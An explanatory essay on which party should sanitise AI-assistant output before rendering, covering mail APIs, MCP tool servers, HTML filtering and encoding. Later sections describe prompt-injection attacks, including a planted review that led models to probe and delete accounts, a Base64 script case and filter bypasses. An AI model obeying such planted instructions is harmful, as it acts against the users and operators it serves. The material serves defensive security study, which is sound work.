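# Who is responsible for sanitising model-generated content before it is rendered

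## How content travels from an inbox to a screen, and four ways to make it safe

AI assistants such as ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini can read a user's email, open web pages and search files, and other software displays the answers they write. Much of the material they read comes from strangers. An email can contain a script, a small program that runs when software displays the message as a web page. It can also contain an image that loads from a stranger's server, or a link whose wording hides its real address. Programmers call making such content harmless before it reaches the screen "sanitising". Mail programs have long sanitised the messages they show. When an assistant reads the email and reports on it to the user, however, the content passes through code from several companies, and they disagree about which of them should sanitise it.

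They also mean different things by "sanitise". Model Context Protocol's *Tools* (2026), part of a specification for connecting assistants to outside services, requires those services to "sanitize tool outputs" but doesn't define the verb. One developer might respond by removing scripts from HTML, the markup language of web pages, to protect the software that displays the answer. Another might search the text for sentences written to give the model orders, to protect the model itself. Neither measure replaces the other. Before asking who is responsible, it therefore helps to know what route the content takes and what someone could do to it on the way.

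### From the sender to the model

Suppose a shop sends a customer an HTML email with a logo, some bold text and a link to track a parcel. The customer asks an assistant whether the parcel has shipped.

The message starts in a mail store that the mail provider runs, using code the provider wrote. The provider knows at least as much about where the message came from as any later party, but even it has to be careful, because the sender's software fills in much of what looks like a record of origin. Google's *REST Resource* for Gmail messages recommends the time Google accepted a message as more reliable than the date in the message's header. The provider knows very little about where the message will go. The same email might end up on a phone, in an archive, on paper or in an assistant's answer.

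Other programs fetch the message through a mail API, a set of requests that the mail provider publishes for this purpose. What they receive depends on which provider hosts the mailbox. Google offers four formats for a Gmail message. Two leave out the body, and the other two deliver it uncleaned, either split into its parts or as the complete original. Microsoft removes potentially unsafe HTML from Outlook messages by default, but a program can request the original by sending a header whose name includes "allow-unsafe-html".

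That next program is often a tool server, which offers functions, called tools, that a model can call, for example to read an inbox. The Model Context Protocol (MCP) is an open protocol that standardises how applications connect to tool servers. In MCP, the host is the application that the user talks to, the server offers the tools, and the client is the part of the host that connects to a server, with one client for each server. Google's *MCP Reference* describes a server as a proxy that translates a service's responses into a format the AI application can understand.

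Google runs such a server for Gmail. As of December 2026, according to Google's *MCP Tools Reference*, its tool for reading a thread returns the plain text of each message by default and supplies the HTML only on request. If a message has no plain text version, the server converts the HTML to plain text or Markdown, a light notation for headings, links and images that many chat programs turn into formatting. The server returns the sender's address in a separate field. These defaults are design choices, and they vary. In a July 2026 edition of the *MCP Tools Reference*, the tool for reading a single message returned everything, including HTML, unless the caller asked for less. The customer can also use another server. Glama's *get_gmail_message_content* documents an independent developer's tool that reads the same mailbox and returns the subject, sender and plain text. The software for this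 hop may therefore come from the mail provider, the customer's employer or an unrelated third party.

The server's developer, whoever that is, learns only what the mail API passes on about a message's origin, and almost nothing about its destination. The designers of the Model Context Protocol intended this. The full conversation stays with the host, and servers should not be able to read it. A request to Google's thread tool has two arguments, a thread identifier and a format. The protocol also has the client program identify itself, so the developer can find out which application is asking. But the request has no field for whether the text will appear in a chat window, a PDF or another email.

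The host application receives the result and passes it to the model. The host's developer can record which tool supplied which text and which user asked for it, and has normally also chosen the component that will display the answer. The host depends on the tool server for the origin of the content, so if the server drops the sender's address, the host cannot restore it.

The host then sends the application's instructions, the customer's question and the email as one stretch of text to a model trained by a company such as Anthropic, OpenAI or Google. The model's developer cannot foresee every program that will display its output. The model has information about where its output will appear only if the host puts it in the prompt.

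### From the answer to the screen

The model returns its answer as a string of characters, which may quote or shorten the shop's email, copy the tracking link or contain a new one. Until then, the sender's address travelled in its own labelled field, but the answer has no such labels. The host's developer can log that the email was among the inputs, but there is no general way to tell which characters of the answer came from it.

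The last component in the path is the renderer, which interprets content as a page or a document. It may be a browser view, a Markdown display, a PDF converter or a mail client. Several developers may share responsibility for this step, since a host developer often uses someone else's Markdown library in a browser made by a third party. Together, they determine exactly what each character will do, but the string they receive carries no record of where it came from. Most disputes about responsibility arise because the content's origin is best known at the start of the path and its destination at the end.

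Another party, the deployer, is the organisation that sets up an assistant for its staff or customers, picks the tool servers and adjusts the settings. In webmail, the equivalent party already has real influence over safety. Open-Xchange's *Email security deprecated* describes a mail program in which the organisation hosting the mail controls the list of permitted HTML tags and can route remote images through its own server, without writing any code that displays a message.

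Now suppose the customer asks the assistant to write something from scratch, such as a web page for a birthday party. The mail store, the mail API and the tool server are no longer involved. The model produces the content, the host receives it and the renderer displays it, so the remaining parties are the developers of the model, host and renderer, and perhaps a deployer. The content may be unsafe even though no stranger wrote it. *LLM05:2025 Improper Output Handling*, from the non-profit Open Worldwide Application Security Project (OWASP), tells developers to treat the model "as any other user" because whoever controls the prompt can control the output. The prompt for the birthday page may still contain the shop's email from ten minutes earlier. If only tool developers were responsible for sanitising content, nobody would be responsible for sanitising this page.

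### Three kinds of harm

The best-known harm is cross-site scripting (XSS), in which an attacker gets a script into a web page that the victim trusts, and the browser runs it with that page's access to the victim's data. The name comes from early attacks that stole data across sites, but OWASP's *Cross Site Scripting Prevention Cheat Sheet* calls it a misnomer because the term now covers the injection of almost any content. Jenkins and Newman (2019), in *RFC 8621*, an internet standard for mail programs, warn that a script running inside a webmail page can read all the user's other messages, and possibly contacts and calendar entries too. It can also redraw the interface to collect passwords, and copy the credentials that keep the user logged in, so that closing the page does not end the attack. Kim, in *Rendering Email Safely*, considers a console that inserts incoming email straight into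 its own page, where the victim only has to open the message for the script to run.

An image can leak data without any script. HTML and Markdown refer to an image by its web address, and a renderer usually fetches the image as soon as it displays the text. Marketers use this to learn that a recipient has opened an email, and from which network address. But a web address can also contain other text. If an assistant's answer includes an image whose address ends with the customer's street and order number, displaying the answer sends both to whoever runs the server at that address, while the customer sees only a picture or a small broken icon.

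The third harm depends on the reader's cooperation. A link can display a bank's name and lead somewhere else because, as Jenkins and Newman point out, the text of an HTML link need not match its target. A form can imitate a login box, and styling instructions can draw a false button over a real one. Open-Xchange found that, in its own product, an image server could reply with an instruction to load a font. The font's server could then demand a password, and the browser would open its own login window on top of the mail program, with wording chosen by the attacker. The HTML in such a message is harmless, so inspecting it more closely would not have revealed the attack.

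### Filtering, encoding, validation and isolation

Developers can use four operations to guard against these harms. OWASP covers the first three in separate sections of version 4 of its Application Security Verification Standard, and groups sandboxing, a form of the fourth, with sanitising.

Markup filtering, or "sanitising" in the narrow sense, means parsing HTML and removing every element and attribute that is not on an allowed list. When Microsoft (2015) introduced filtering for the Outlook API, it gave the example of a message with a bold word followed by a script. The filter removes the script and keeps the word in bold. A list of forbidden elements goes out of date whenever browsers gain a new feature, so Jenkins and Newman strongly recommend listing what is allowed instead. They add that a filter is completely accurate only if it parses the HTML the same way the renderer will, because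 two parsers can read the same faulty markup as different documents. OWASP adds that modifying the content after filtering can undo the protection. Even well-maintained filtering libraries have had vulnerabilities. A filter that permits links will also let deceptive ones through, because they have the same structure as honest ones.

Encoding keeps all of the content but rewrites special characters so that a given renderer shows them as text instead of interpreting them. An HTML encoder, for example, turns `<` into `&lt;`, which the browser displays as an angle bracket instead of treating it as the start of a tag. The reader sees exactly what the author typed, which is a drawback when the author wants formatting. The shop's bold text would appear as plain words with visible tags around them. OWASP therefore recommends encoding where an application should display text as typed, and filtering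 where people need to supply formatting.

Validation means checking that content has an expected form and rejecting it otherwise. For example, an order number must have eight digits, and a tracking link must begin with `https` and lead to the shop's own domain. Validation doesn't repair content, so it suits short fields with a known form but is of little use for the body of a letter. Unlike the previous two operations by themselves, it can test where the address of a link or image leads.

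Isolation lets active content run where it cannot reach the user's data or the surrounding application. Active content is anything that makes the renderer do something, such as run a script, load a remote image or calculate a formula. Web developers usually isolate it in a sandboxed iframe, a page embedded in another page with restricted powers. At the strictest setting, according to Jenkins and Newman, the browser disables scripts and forms in the embedded page, keeps it from drawing outside its frame and treats it as coming from a separate, anonymous site. Developers can restore some of those powers. The Model Context Protocol (2026) uses sandboxed iframes for interactive HTML that is meant to run.

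A sandbox does not stop the embedded page from loading images. For that, developers add a Content Security Policy (CSP), a set of rules sent with a web page that limit where the browser may load scripts and images from and where it may connect. OWASP recommends a CSP as an additional layer but warns against relying on it as the main defence, because a policy is easy to get wrong. Kim's article contains an example, apparently unintended. It describes AgentMail, a company that provides email accounts for AI agents and uses a filter, a sandboxed iframe and a CSP to show messages to the agents' human owners. Kim presents the CSP as the layer that blocks images from unknown servers, and gives a tracking image as an example. However, the policy printed in the article allows images from any `https` address, so it would not block the tracking image, which has one.

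Open-Xchange's policy also permits `https` images, but a separate step blocks them until the user clicks to show them. Because of an old bug in Safari's browser engine, the company has to allow scripts in the sandbox there so that its own program can receive clicks from the message frame. If a script in a message gets past the filter on Safari, the CSP still stops it from running, even though the sandbox would allow it.

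### Screening text for the model

All four operations protect a renderer and the person looking at it, whereas injection screening protects the model. Prompt injection occurs when a model treats text in the data it reads as instructions. In *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, written for the UK's National Cyber Security Centre in December 2025, David C gives the example of a job applicant who hides a sentence in a CV telling the recruiter's AI system to approve it. Screening scans incoming text for such sentences and blocks, removes or flags them.

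Some products also call this screening "sanitising", but it can achieve less than encoding. A browser has fixed rules that separate text from markup, so an encoder that follows them can guarantee that a given character stays text. A language model has no such rules. It predicts the next piece of text from all the text so far, and David C argues that it has no internal distinction between data and instructions that anyone could enforce. There is no equivalent of `&lt;` for a prompt. Training a model to give priority to its real instructions, or marking the email as data, makes an attack harder. Lists of forbidden phrases are less effective, because an attacker can keep rephrasing. Screening only makes a successful attack less likely, and David C advises designing the system on the assumption that some attacks will get through.

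An email can pass either check and fail the other. The applicant's sentence contains no markup, so a filter leaves it alone. A script with no message for the model may pass a screen. It does nothing while the model reads it, but becomes dangerous if the host later gives a browser the original email or an answer that copies the script. Converting an email to plain text removes the scripts, but a sentence the sender hid in white letters on a white background may survive and reach the model looking like all the others. OWASP lists the two problems separately among its ten risks for applications built on language models in 2026, with prompt injection first and improper output handling last, SC Media reports.

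### One string in five places

Text is always encoded for a particular destination, and destinations differ widely. Suppose the subject line of an email is `="a"<b1`. It begins with an equals sign and contains quotation marks and an angle bracket. This subject line is harmless, but an attacker could use the same three characters to cause harm.

| Destination | What the unaltered string does | What the destination needs | Result |
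|---|---|---|---|
| HTML text | `<b1` opens a tag, and the reader sees only `="a"` | HTML encoding of the angle bracket | `="a"&lt;b1` |
| HTML attribute in double quotation marks | The first `"` ends the value, and the browser reads what follows as a new attribute | HTML encoding that covers quotation marks | `=&quot;a&quot;&lt;b1` |
| Link, as a search term within the address | The first `"` cuts the address short | URL encoding, then attribute encoding | `%3D%22a%22%3Cb1` |
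| Spreadsheet cell | The program compares the letter a with cell B1 and shows TRUE or FALSE | A cell stored as text | `="a"<b1`, as text |
| Model's prompt | It joins the rest of the prompt | No encoding gives a guarantee; marking it as data lowers the risk | `="a"<b1`, marked as data |

The form for the attribute also works in HTML text, so the first two destinations can share an encoder, but the others can't use it. In a spreadsheet, `=&quot;a&quot;&lt;b1` still starts with an equals sign, so the program will still try to calculate it. The string that is safe in a text cell still has an unescaped angle bracket when someone copies it into a web page. For links, URL encoding is right for a search term inside an address but wrong for a complete address. If the email supplies the whole link, the application has to validate it. OWASP advises accepting only `http` and `https` addresses, since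 some other kinds run a script when clicked. In some places, such as inside a script, the Software Engineering Institute (SEI) at Carnegie Mellon University considers some uses of untrusted data impossible to secure.

More drastic cleaning would not cover every case either. The URL-encoded form is inert in the first four destinations, but in three of them the reader would see a jumble of percent signs. Deleting everything except letters and digits leaves `ab1`, which is also inert in the first four but is no longer the subject line. OWASP concedes that restricting input to letters and digits can work for very specific applications, but email needs other characters for prices, quotations and names like O'Brien. Even this method fails in the fifth destination, because the applicant's sentence to the recruiter's system consists of ordinary words that mean the same without punctuation.

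Encoding twice also causes trouble. If a tool server turns `<` into `&lt;` and the renderer then encodes the ampersand, as it should with any text it receives, the reader sees the four characters `&lt;` instead of an angle bracket. The text is safe but displays incorrectly, so a developer may be tempted to switch off one of the encoders. To choose the right row of the table, a developer must know where the string is going, but Google's thread tool receives only a thread identifier and a format.

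Structured data can still carry a script. Many tools and models return their results in JSON, a format of named fields, together with a schema that states which fields must be present and what type each must have. Software can validate the result against the schema and reject it if, for example, a field is missing or contains a number where text belongs. But the schema for Google's thread tool gives the subject, the plain text and the HTML body the same type, "string", so a script in any of them passes validation.

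Eric (2026), in *輸出端防禦*, a Chinese-language article on output-side defences, tested this with a small local model that had to summarise an event as JSON with four text fields. In five runs the model received ordinary material, and in five more the material included instructions to put hostile HTML in the summary and repeat a secret marker. All five outputs from the attacked runs contained the attempted injection. Four satisfied the schema, and all four became active HTML when the test program inserted them into a page without encoding. The fifth failed the check only because a fragment of script had broken the JSON. Eric used a non-executing parser instead of a browser, so the experiment shows text turning into markup but does not measure how often an attack would succeed.

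The same ten outputs also went through a defended route, which checked the schema, reviewed the content for the marker and for web addresses, and then encoded the text for HTML. All five ordinary summaries passed with their wording intact. The other five produced no active HTML because the earlier checks rejected them before encoding. In a separate set of fixed test strings, some contained script tags or event attributes but neither the marker nor a web address. The content review let these pass, and the encoder turned them into visible text that a browser would not run.

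## The case for making the renderer responsible

In Eric's experiment, the encoder at the end of the route neutralised script tags that the earlier checks had let through. That result suggests a simple rule, that whoever controls the last step before the screen should make the content safe. The argument for the rule has four premises:

1. The harm a string can do depends on where it ends up, and only the renderer's developer can be sure where that is.
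2. Everything the user sees passes through a renderer, whatever route it took to get there.
3. A filter is reliable only if it parses content in the same way as the renderer.
4. The renderer's developer cannot tell from a string whether anyone upstream has already cleaned it.

The subject line needed different treatment in five places because the right treatment depends on where the text will appear. Everything passes through a renderer, including the birthday page, which a browser has to display even though no tool server ever handles it. When a renderer receives the characters `&lt;`, there is no way to determine from the string alone whether a tool server encoded an angle bracket or the author typed those four characters while explaining HTML to a colleague.

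But the renderer is rarely one company's product. In *Rendering Markdown Comments Safely*, Barrientos (2026) describes marked.js, a library that many websites use to turn Markdown into HTML. By default, marked.js keeps any HTML the writer included, even an image tag with a script that runs when the image fails to load. Its maintainers recommend in the documentation that the output be cleaned with a separate filter, which leaves the duty to the developer who inserts the HTML into the page. In an AI assistant, that is normally the host's developer.

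### The end-to-end argument

This reasoning is older than the web. In *End-to-End Arguments in System Design*, Saltzer, Reed and Clark (1984) argued that many functions in a computer network, such as error correction and encryption, can work completely and correctly only with the help of the applications at the endpoints. A version inside the network may be redundant, or add too little to justify the resources it uses.

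Saltzer and colleagues give the example of copying a file from a disk on one computer to a disk on another. The file can be damaged on the line, in a router between the networks, or while a computer reads or writes the disk. Even if the network corrects every transmission error, a faulty disk can still spoil the copy, so a careful application has to check the final file anyway. The application then relies on that check, rather than on error correction inside the network, to ensure that the copy is correct. Error correction inside the network may still save time by reducing retries, and they accept such partial measures as performance enhancements.

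A mail API can remove dangerous tags from a message, but the tool server, the model and the Markdown library can all change the text afterwards, so somebody still has to check the final version. The API's filter may reduce the number of attacks that reach the renderer, but the renderer's developer cannot rely on it.

The comparison with file transfer is imperfect, though. When two people copy a file, both usually want the copy to succeed. With email, the sender may be the attacker, so only the receiving end can be relied on to check the content, which strengthens the case for the renderer. But a computer receiving a file can test exactly whether the copy matches the original. A renderer has no harmless original to compare with, so its developer must write rules about what is dangerous, and those rules may be wrong. The end-to-end argument therefore shows that a check at the end is necessary,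 but not that it is enough.

### Filtering the wrong version of the text

Assistants often answer in Markdown, which creates a problem for anyone who filters the text before rendering. A Markdown link is visible text in square brackets followed by an address in parentheses. If the address begins with `javascript:`, a browser may run the rest of it as a script when the user clicks the link.

Suppose a tool server runs an HTML filter on Markdown text that contains a link to a script. The text has no HTML tags yet, so the filter finds nothing to remove. The host then converts the Markdown to HTML with a library that does not check addresses, which produces a working link to the script. The filter worked as designed, and it would have removed the address if the host had run it after the conversion.

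Filtering before Markdown is converted to HTML can also damage harmless text. Markdown lets a writer put a web address between angle brackets to make it a link, as in `<https://example.com>`. An HTML filter that runs first treats this as an unknown tag and deletes it. It may also delete a tag that an assistant quotes as sample code in a programming lesson. After conversion, the address is an ordinary link and the sample is encoded text, so the filter can leave both alone.

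The order matters even when every step works on HTML, because later changes can undo the filtering. Cure53, the security firm behind the widely used filter *DOMPurify*, tells developers in its documentation to make sure that no library they use after filtering changes the HTML. Sonar, which makes code analysis tools, calls the damage from such changes "desanitization".

A filter can fail even if its output is never edited afterwards, because it may parse HTML differently from the browser. *Parse Me Baby One More Time* examined filters that run on servers rather than in the browser. The researchers built a program to generate HTML fragments that are hard to parse, and ran them through 11 filters in five programming languages. The filters often parsed the fragments differently from the browser, and every filter had several faults. An attacker can use such a difference to get a script past the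 filter, or to make the filter turn harmless markup into a working attack. Sonar showed that one such difference in the note-taking program Joplin let an attacker run commands on the user's computer.

A flaw from February 2026 shows how much a server-side developer would have to know to sanitise content safely. According to GitLab's *HtmlSanitizer has a bypass via template tag* (2026), the HtmlSanitizer library did not check the contents of a `template` element if the developer had allowed that tag. Browsers do not usually display those contents. But Chromium, which Chrome is built on, flattens elements nested more than 512 levels deep, so an attacker could force the unchecked contents onto the page by nesting tags deeply enough. To anticipate this, the library's maintainers would have needed to know about Chromium's depth limit.

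### Open-Xchange and the mail standard

Open-Xchange has moved work from the server to the browser for partly the same reason. Its middleware, the server software between the mail store and the user's browser, used to clean HTML messages, tidy their markup and fetch every external image for the reader. Now the browser program downloads the unmodified message and handles all of its display. The company moved the tidying, the blocking of external content and the handling of images. It says filtering did not move, because the browser program had already been filtering messages with DOMPurify for years.

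It gives three reasons. First, the browser is the best engine for HTML and CSS (the language for styling web pages), so displaying the original markup avoids errors that the server introduced while tidying it. Second, a single server fetched everyone's images, and large content networks such as Cloudflare and Akamai took it for a bot and blocked it, which broke images for whole organisations. Third, putting everything in one place ended "a confusing split of responsibilities between server and client".

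Only the point about tidying errors supports the premise about parsing. The blocked images were a practical problem unrelated to which component interprets HTML correctly. Clear ownership is a good reason to give one party the whole job, but a company could equally have given that job to the server.

The move also reopened an attack in which an image server makes the browser open a login window over the mail program. Fetching the images through the server had happened to prevent this attack, so when Open-Xchange stopped doing that, it had to block the attack with a strict CSP on the message frame. A developer who removes an upstream safeguard because the renderer should do the work should therefore first find out what else the safeguard was preventing. Open-Xchange still offers the old image route as an option because it hides the reader's network address from the sender. Keeping a partial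 measure for a side benefit fits the end-to-end argument quite well.

The JSON Meta Application Protocol (JMAP) lets mail programs fetch messages from a server, and its standard for mail also covers how programs display them. Jenkins and Newman, the standard's editors, included a security section called "HTML Email Display", with advice on allowed lists, matching parsers and sandboxed iframes. Jenkins (2018), who worked at the mail provider Fastmail, had sent a draft to a group of web security specialists for review. In the section, the editors write that clients rendering HTML email "should" weigh the risks, especially in webmail, where a stranger's HTML sits beside the program's own. This is advice, which is weaker than a requirement, but they directed it at the receiving program, whereas Microsoft filters Outlook messages by default before a program receives them.

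### When a model carries the attack

When a language model generates the content, a dangerous string may not exist until just before display. *From Prompt Injection to Web Exploitation* (Tsigkopoulos and Ntantogian, 2026) describes a 2024 case in which a researcher gave DeepSeek's chatbot a script disguised in Base64, a way of writing data as ordinary letters and digits. He asked the model to decode it, and the website displayed the answer as live HTML. The script could then read the user's login token. A markup filter on the incoming prompt would have found no tags. The paper places the flaw in the display step and treats the model as the carrier of the attack.

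They tested the same idea on a different flaw, server-side request forgery, which lets an attacker make a server send a request to an address outsiders can't reach. Their test application, TicketOracle, is a concert website with a chatbot. The chatbot's model has one tool, which fetches any web address the model supplies, and they deliberately left out every check on that address. An administrative interface on the same machine accepts only local requests, so the tool can reach it but a visitor can't.

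In four direct attacks, the attacker used the chat to make the model probe a port, read user records, delete an account, or trigger a change that produced no visible reply. In an indirect attack, the attacker hid instructions in a concert review, and the model read them when an innocent visitor asked about the concert. The tests, run in April 2026, consisted of ten trials of each attack on seven models. The attacks were repeated with a stricter prompt that listed the permitted addresses and told the model to refuse all others. This prompt stopped every direct attack, but the planted review included a false notice that more addresses were now permitted.

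| Model | Direct attacks, original prompt (successes in 40 trials) | Planted review, original prompt (successes in 10) | Planted review, stricter prompt (successes in 10) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.3 70B | 40 | 6 | 10 |
| DeepSeek R1 | 37 | 0 | 0 |
| Qwen3 Coder 480B | 36 | 0 | 0 |
| Gemini 3 Pro Preview | 17 | 0 | 0 |
| GPT-oss 120B | 13 | 5 | 0 |
| GPT-5.2 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

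The stricter prompt protected GPT-oss but made Llama more vulnerable. The model read the list of permitted addresses as text, so a stranger's text could contradict it. Every run lacked the same check on addresses, while the choice of model affected how often the attack succeeded. Tsigkopoulos and Ntantogian conclude that the application is at fault and that its code should validate the model's output before acting on it.

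The experiment supports the first half of that conclusion better than the second. It shows that an application cannot safely leave the check to whichever model it uses. But it did not include a version with the check in the code, so it did not measure how well the recommended remedy works. It covered only one application, and each set of ten trials ran within a single conversation, where earlier refusals may have affected later ones. The paper also analyses cross-site scripting but does not test it. A tool that fetches an address resembles a renderer, since both act on whatever string they receive, but the results in the table are for fetching.

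*Shifting from Injection to Interaction* (Singh, Abuadbba and colleagues, 2026), a survey of web security and language models, also describes models as intermediaries that spread older web flaws. It matches OWASP's risk of improper output handling to an existing entry in a public catalogue of software weaknesses, the one for failing to encode or escape output properly.

This weakness has appeared in Drupal, a free system for running websites, which has optional modules that add features such as a chatbot. Drupal's *AI (Artificial Intelligence)* (2026), a security advisory of 2 September, reported that the chatbot did not sufficiently sanitise structured results in older agent setups. An attacker who could plant instructions in the site's editorial content might get a script onto a page. Drupal rated the risk 10 out of 25 because the attack was complex, required broad permissions and affected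 only uncommon configurations. The advisory lists no known exploit.

This was the third such advisory for the same module in nine months. Drupal's *SA-CONTRIB-2025-119* (2025) had reported that the module did not filter model responses well enough, and Drupal's advisory of June 2026 concerned previews of model-written HTML and Markdown. In July, Drupal's *SA-CONTRIB-2026-076* (2026) described a separate module that sends a page and its readers' comments to a model for analysis, converts the Markdown reply to HTML and shows the report to privileged users. Drupal already had a filtering system, but the module's developers did not send the report through it and relied on the model's output being safe. In each case Drupal treated the problem as a flaw in the module that displayed the text. The repeated advisories also show that developers who are responsible for filtering and have a working filter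 can still forget to use it.

### Failing filters and the browser's own filter

Making the renderer's developer responsible does little good if the filter itself fails. In PortSwigger's *Scalable Vector Grief* (2026), web security researcher Gareth Heyes bypassed six of eight filters for SVG, an image format that can contain scripts. In PortSwigger's *HyperText Mischief Language* (2026), he attacked fifteen popular HTML filters. These were much harder to defeat, probably because more people use and examine them, but some failed too.

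His methods included overflowing a filter with coded characters, escaping from comments and text boxes, exploiting a quirk in how Safari parses HTML, and using a new HTML feature. The Safari attack means that a filter that parsed HTML exactly as Chrome does could still let through a script that runs only in Safari. A library's maintainers therefore have to keep up with changes in several browsers.

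These failures are a reason to add a second barrier behind the filter, such as a sandboxed iframe or a CSP, and the developer who controls the page is the one who can add it. They are not a reason to filter only upstream, because a tool developer would choose from the same kinds of library and would know less about the user's browser. Some attacks also work without malicious content. In the October article, PortSwigger described a response header, which is information that a server sends with a file, that could run a script in Firefox although the file was harmless.

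Browser makers have begun to supply a filter, the HTML Sanitizer API. As Searchlight Cyber's *Two Bypasses for Chrome's Sanitizer API* (2026) explains, DOMPurify normally parses the HTML, removes what is dangerous and returns text, which the browser then parses again. The second parse can produce a different page from the one DOMPurify checked. The new API's `setHTML()` function filters the content and inserts the result directly, so there is no second parse. DOMPurify can also return parsed elements instead of text, but few developers use that option. The specification for `setHTML()` also requires that no setting let a script through.

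Chrome 146 broke that promise in two ways. Its filter checked for two exact spellings of a dangerous attribute name, but the browser's SVG code also accepted a longer one. The filter also ignored a script address it treated as invalid, but submitting a form rewrote that address into a valid one. In both cases, two parts of the same browser interpreted the same characters differently. Google had patched both flaws by 3 March 2026 and released the fixes in Chrome 147 on 7 April. A shared parser is also not enough if the filter's rules are wrong. An earlier article, PortSwigger's *Bypassing Firefox's HTML Sanitizer API*, found that Firefox's filter let an SVG image import content from the same website, where an attacker might have uploaded a malicious file.

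A built-in filter still has the practical advantage that when the browser's maker repairs it, every website that uses it gets the repair with the next browser update. But Chrome 146 and Firefox 148 introduced the function only in early 2026, and in December MDN's *HTML Sanitizer API*, a reference page for web developers, still listed its availability as limited because some of the most widely used browsers lack it. Barrientos applies one set of rules through both `setHTML()` and DOMPurify. The filter's guarantee also covers only scripts, and at its most permissive setting it allows everything else, including remote images and misleading links.

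### One application, several renderers

Most applications have several renderers. Barrientos follows one comment to the discussion thread, a preview, a notifications menu and an email. An assistant's answer may appear in just as many places. *The Hidden Risk of Corporate AI Models* (Hensitskyi, 2026) describes a security test in which hidden instructions led an AI agent to place a persistent script in a view called "Proposed Changes". A team that had carefully protected its main chat window could easily overlook such a view.

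Upstream filtering cannot fully solve this, because a preview, a menu and an email may need different treatment. A browser feature called Trusted Types can help developers find the places where they forgot to sanitise content. Web pages have long used a property named `innerHTML` to turn text into HTML without filtering it. Once a site turns on Trusted Types through its Content Security Policy, the browser blocks plain text there unless it has gone through a policy that the site's developers wrote. A forgotten view then stops working, which is inconvenient but much safer than running a stranger's script. Chrome introduced Trusted Types in 2020, and Safari and Firefox have since added support.

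The browser checks only that the policy ran, so a policy that returns every text unchanged would satisfy it. Trusted Types also don't stop a script that a server built into the page before sending it. And they can't protect the comment sent by email, because the last renderer is then the recipient's mail program, which the website's developers don't control. Whoever composes the message has to choose content that is safe in mail programs they have never seen.

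### Text without a sender

The hardest objection for the renderer's developer is that an answer mixes text from trusted and untrusted sources. Webmail developers have a similar problem. Heyes (2026) observes in *CSS:the bomb inside your inbox* that webmail programs often show a stranger's styling inside their own trusted interface and rely on filtering to make it safe. An assistant's answer is even more mixed, because a single sentence may combine the model's own words with a phrase from an email.

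The renderer's developer can treat all model-generated content as untrusted. Blocking scripts makes almost no difference to users, since a summary of an email hardly ever needs to run one. Blocking every remote image affects them more, because they lose product photographs and charts. But allowing remote images also lets through those that leak data in their addresses, which a markup filter cannot tell from harmless ones. Deceptive links pose the same problem.

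Open-Xchange lets the reader decide whether to show images and whether to trust a particular sender in future. This works because every email has a sender's address, but an answer that summarises five emails has no such address. A host's developer could offer the same choice only if the tool server and the host had both kept a record of which sender each image came from.

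## The case for making the tool responsible

The first argument for making the tool responsible is that content is easiest to treat as untrusted while its origin is still on record. The tool server has the sender's address, which the finished answer lacks, and the server's developer knows that outsiders wrote many of the messages.

Many host applications may connect to one tool server, so a single fix by its developer protects them all. If the hosts are responsible, each has to make the fix itself, and some will not. Programmers also tend to keep default settings, which is a reason to make the defaults safe. Most requests to an assistant are about what a message says. A customer waiting for a parcel, for example, needs the shop's text and perhaps the link, but not the styling or scripts.

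The HTML filters that researchers defeated had to keep some markup while removing the rest, which is hard to do safely. A tool that returns only text keeps no markup, so the browser has nothing to parse in an unexpected way, as long as the host encodes the text before displaying it.

### Two mail APIs with opposite defaults

In Microsoft's *Message Body property will filter unsafe HTML by default* (2015), a notice of 3 September, the company told developers that the Outlook API would strip any potentially unsafe HTML from message bodies unless the calling program asked otherwise. The notice gives this body as an example:

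```
<html><body><b>Bold</b><script>alert('Alert!');</script></body></html>
```

After filtering, the API returns this:

```
<html><body><b>Bold</b></body></html>
```

A program that needs the first version has to add the line `Prefer: outlook.allow-unsafe-html` to its request. Microsoft introduced the filter in its live service over the following weeks, so existing programs began to receive cleaned messages without any change by their developers.

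Microsoft still documents this default for Microsoft Graph, the API through which programs now reach Outlook mail, along with a separate setting that returns the body as plain text. When a program asks for plain text, the response includes a line confirming that the server applied the preference. The documentation gives JavaScript as an example of what the filter removes but has no complete list, so a host's developer can't tell from it whether the filter would also remove a remote image or a deceptive link.

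The Gmail API has no equivalent, since none of Google's formats contains a cleaned body. Suppose a programmer repeats the mistake in Kim's example and builds a support console that inserts each incoming email straight into its own page. The same code never receives the script when it is connected to Outlook, but receives it and may run it when connected to Gmail.

Gmail's design can leave an inexperienced developer with a vulnerability. Under Microsoft's, developers who need the message as the sender wrote it, such as those building backup programs and full mail clients, know to ask for it and can do so with one line of code. Google's choice is still defensible, since these programs do need the original, and Open-Xchange deliberately delivers unmodified messages to its browser program for cleaning. Microsoft's notice has no figures on attacks or on how many programs ask for the original,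 so the number of vulnerabilities its design has prevented is unknown.

### How far one repair reaches

Fixing the tool protects every host only if they all use the same tool, and for Gmail they often don't. In *gmail-mcp*, klodr counts 29 standalone Gmail projects and 323 forks, or independently editable copies, of the original Gmail tool server. The original's developer stopped maintaining it in August 2025, leaving more than 70 proposed changes unmerged. A fault in that server could persist in hundreds of copies, and nobody could repair them all.

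From 1 February 2027, Google will require external AI agents to get data from Gmail and its other Workspace services through Google's own MCP servers or its command-line program, which calls the same servers. An organisation's internal agents are exempt. Because Google runs those servers, a safer default would reach every external agent that follows the policy without anyone installing an update, but a faulty default would reach them just as quickly.

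### What email tools pass to the model

Google has already changed one such default. Its Gmail server entered developer preview on 22 April 2026, according to Google's *Gmail API release notes*, and its Workspace servers became generally available in November, according to Releasebot's *Google Workspace Updates & Release Notes*. In an early edition of the reference page, the thread tool returned the HTML body by default, but by December the default was plain text. Google gives no reason on the page, and safety may not have been the only one. An independent developer's Gmail server, listed by Glama, omits HTML because bodies can be "excessively large", and long inputs make a model slower and more expensive to run.

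Tools that prefer text handle HTML-only messages in different ways. Google's server converts the HTML, and Arcade, which makes tools for AI agents, strips the tags from Outlook messages by default. *claudette 0.5.3*, an open-source assistant for models that run on the user's own computer, substitutes a placeholder that shows an HTML body exists but doesn't let the model read it. If the shop sent only HTML, this assistant might not be able to tell the customer whether the parcel had shipped.

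The same program labels each email body it passes on by putting it between tags that give the sender, subject and date. Its standing instructions tell the model to treat anything inside the tags as data. A hostile sender could type the closing tag in a message to end the labelled part early, so the program rewrites closing tags, including versions with extra spaces, unusual capitals or HTML encoding. Its developer decided not to handle look-alike letters from other alphabets. A larger gap is that the function also returns Gmail's snippet, a short extract from the message, in a field outside the tags, so part of a stranger's email reaches the model unlabelled.

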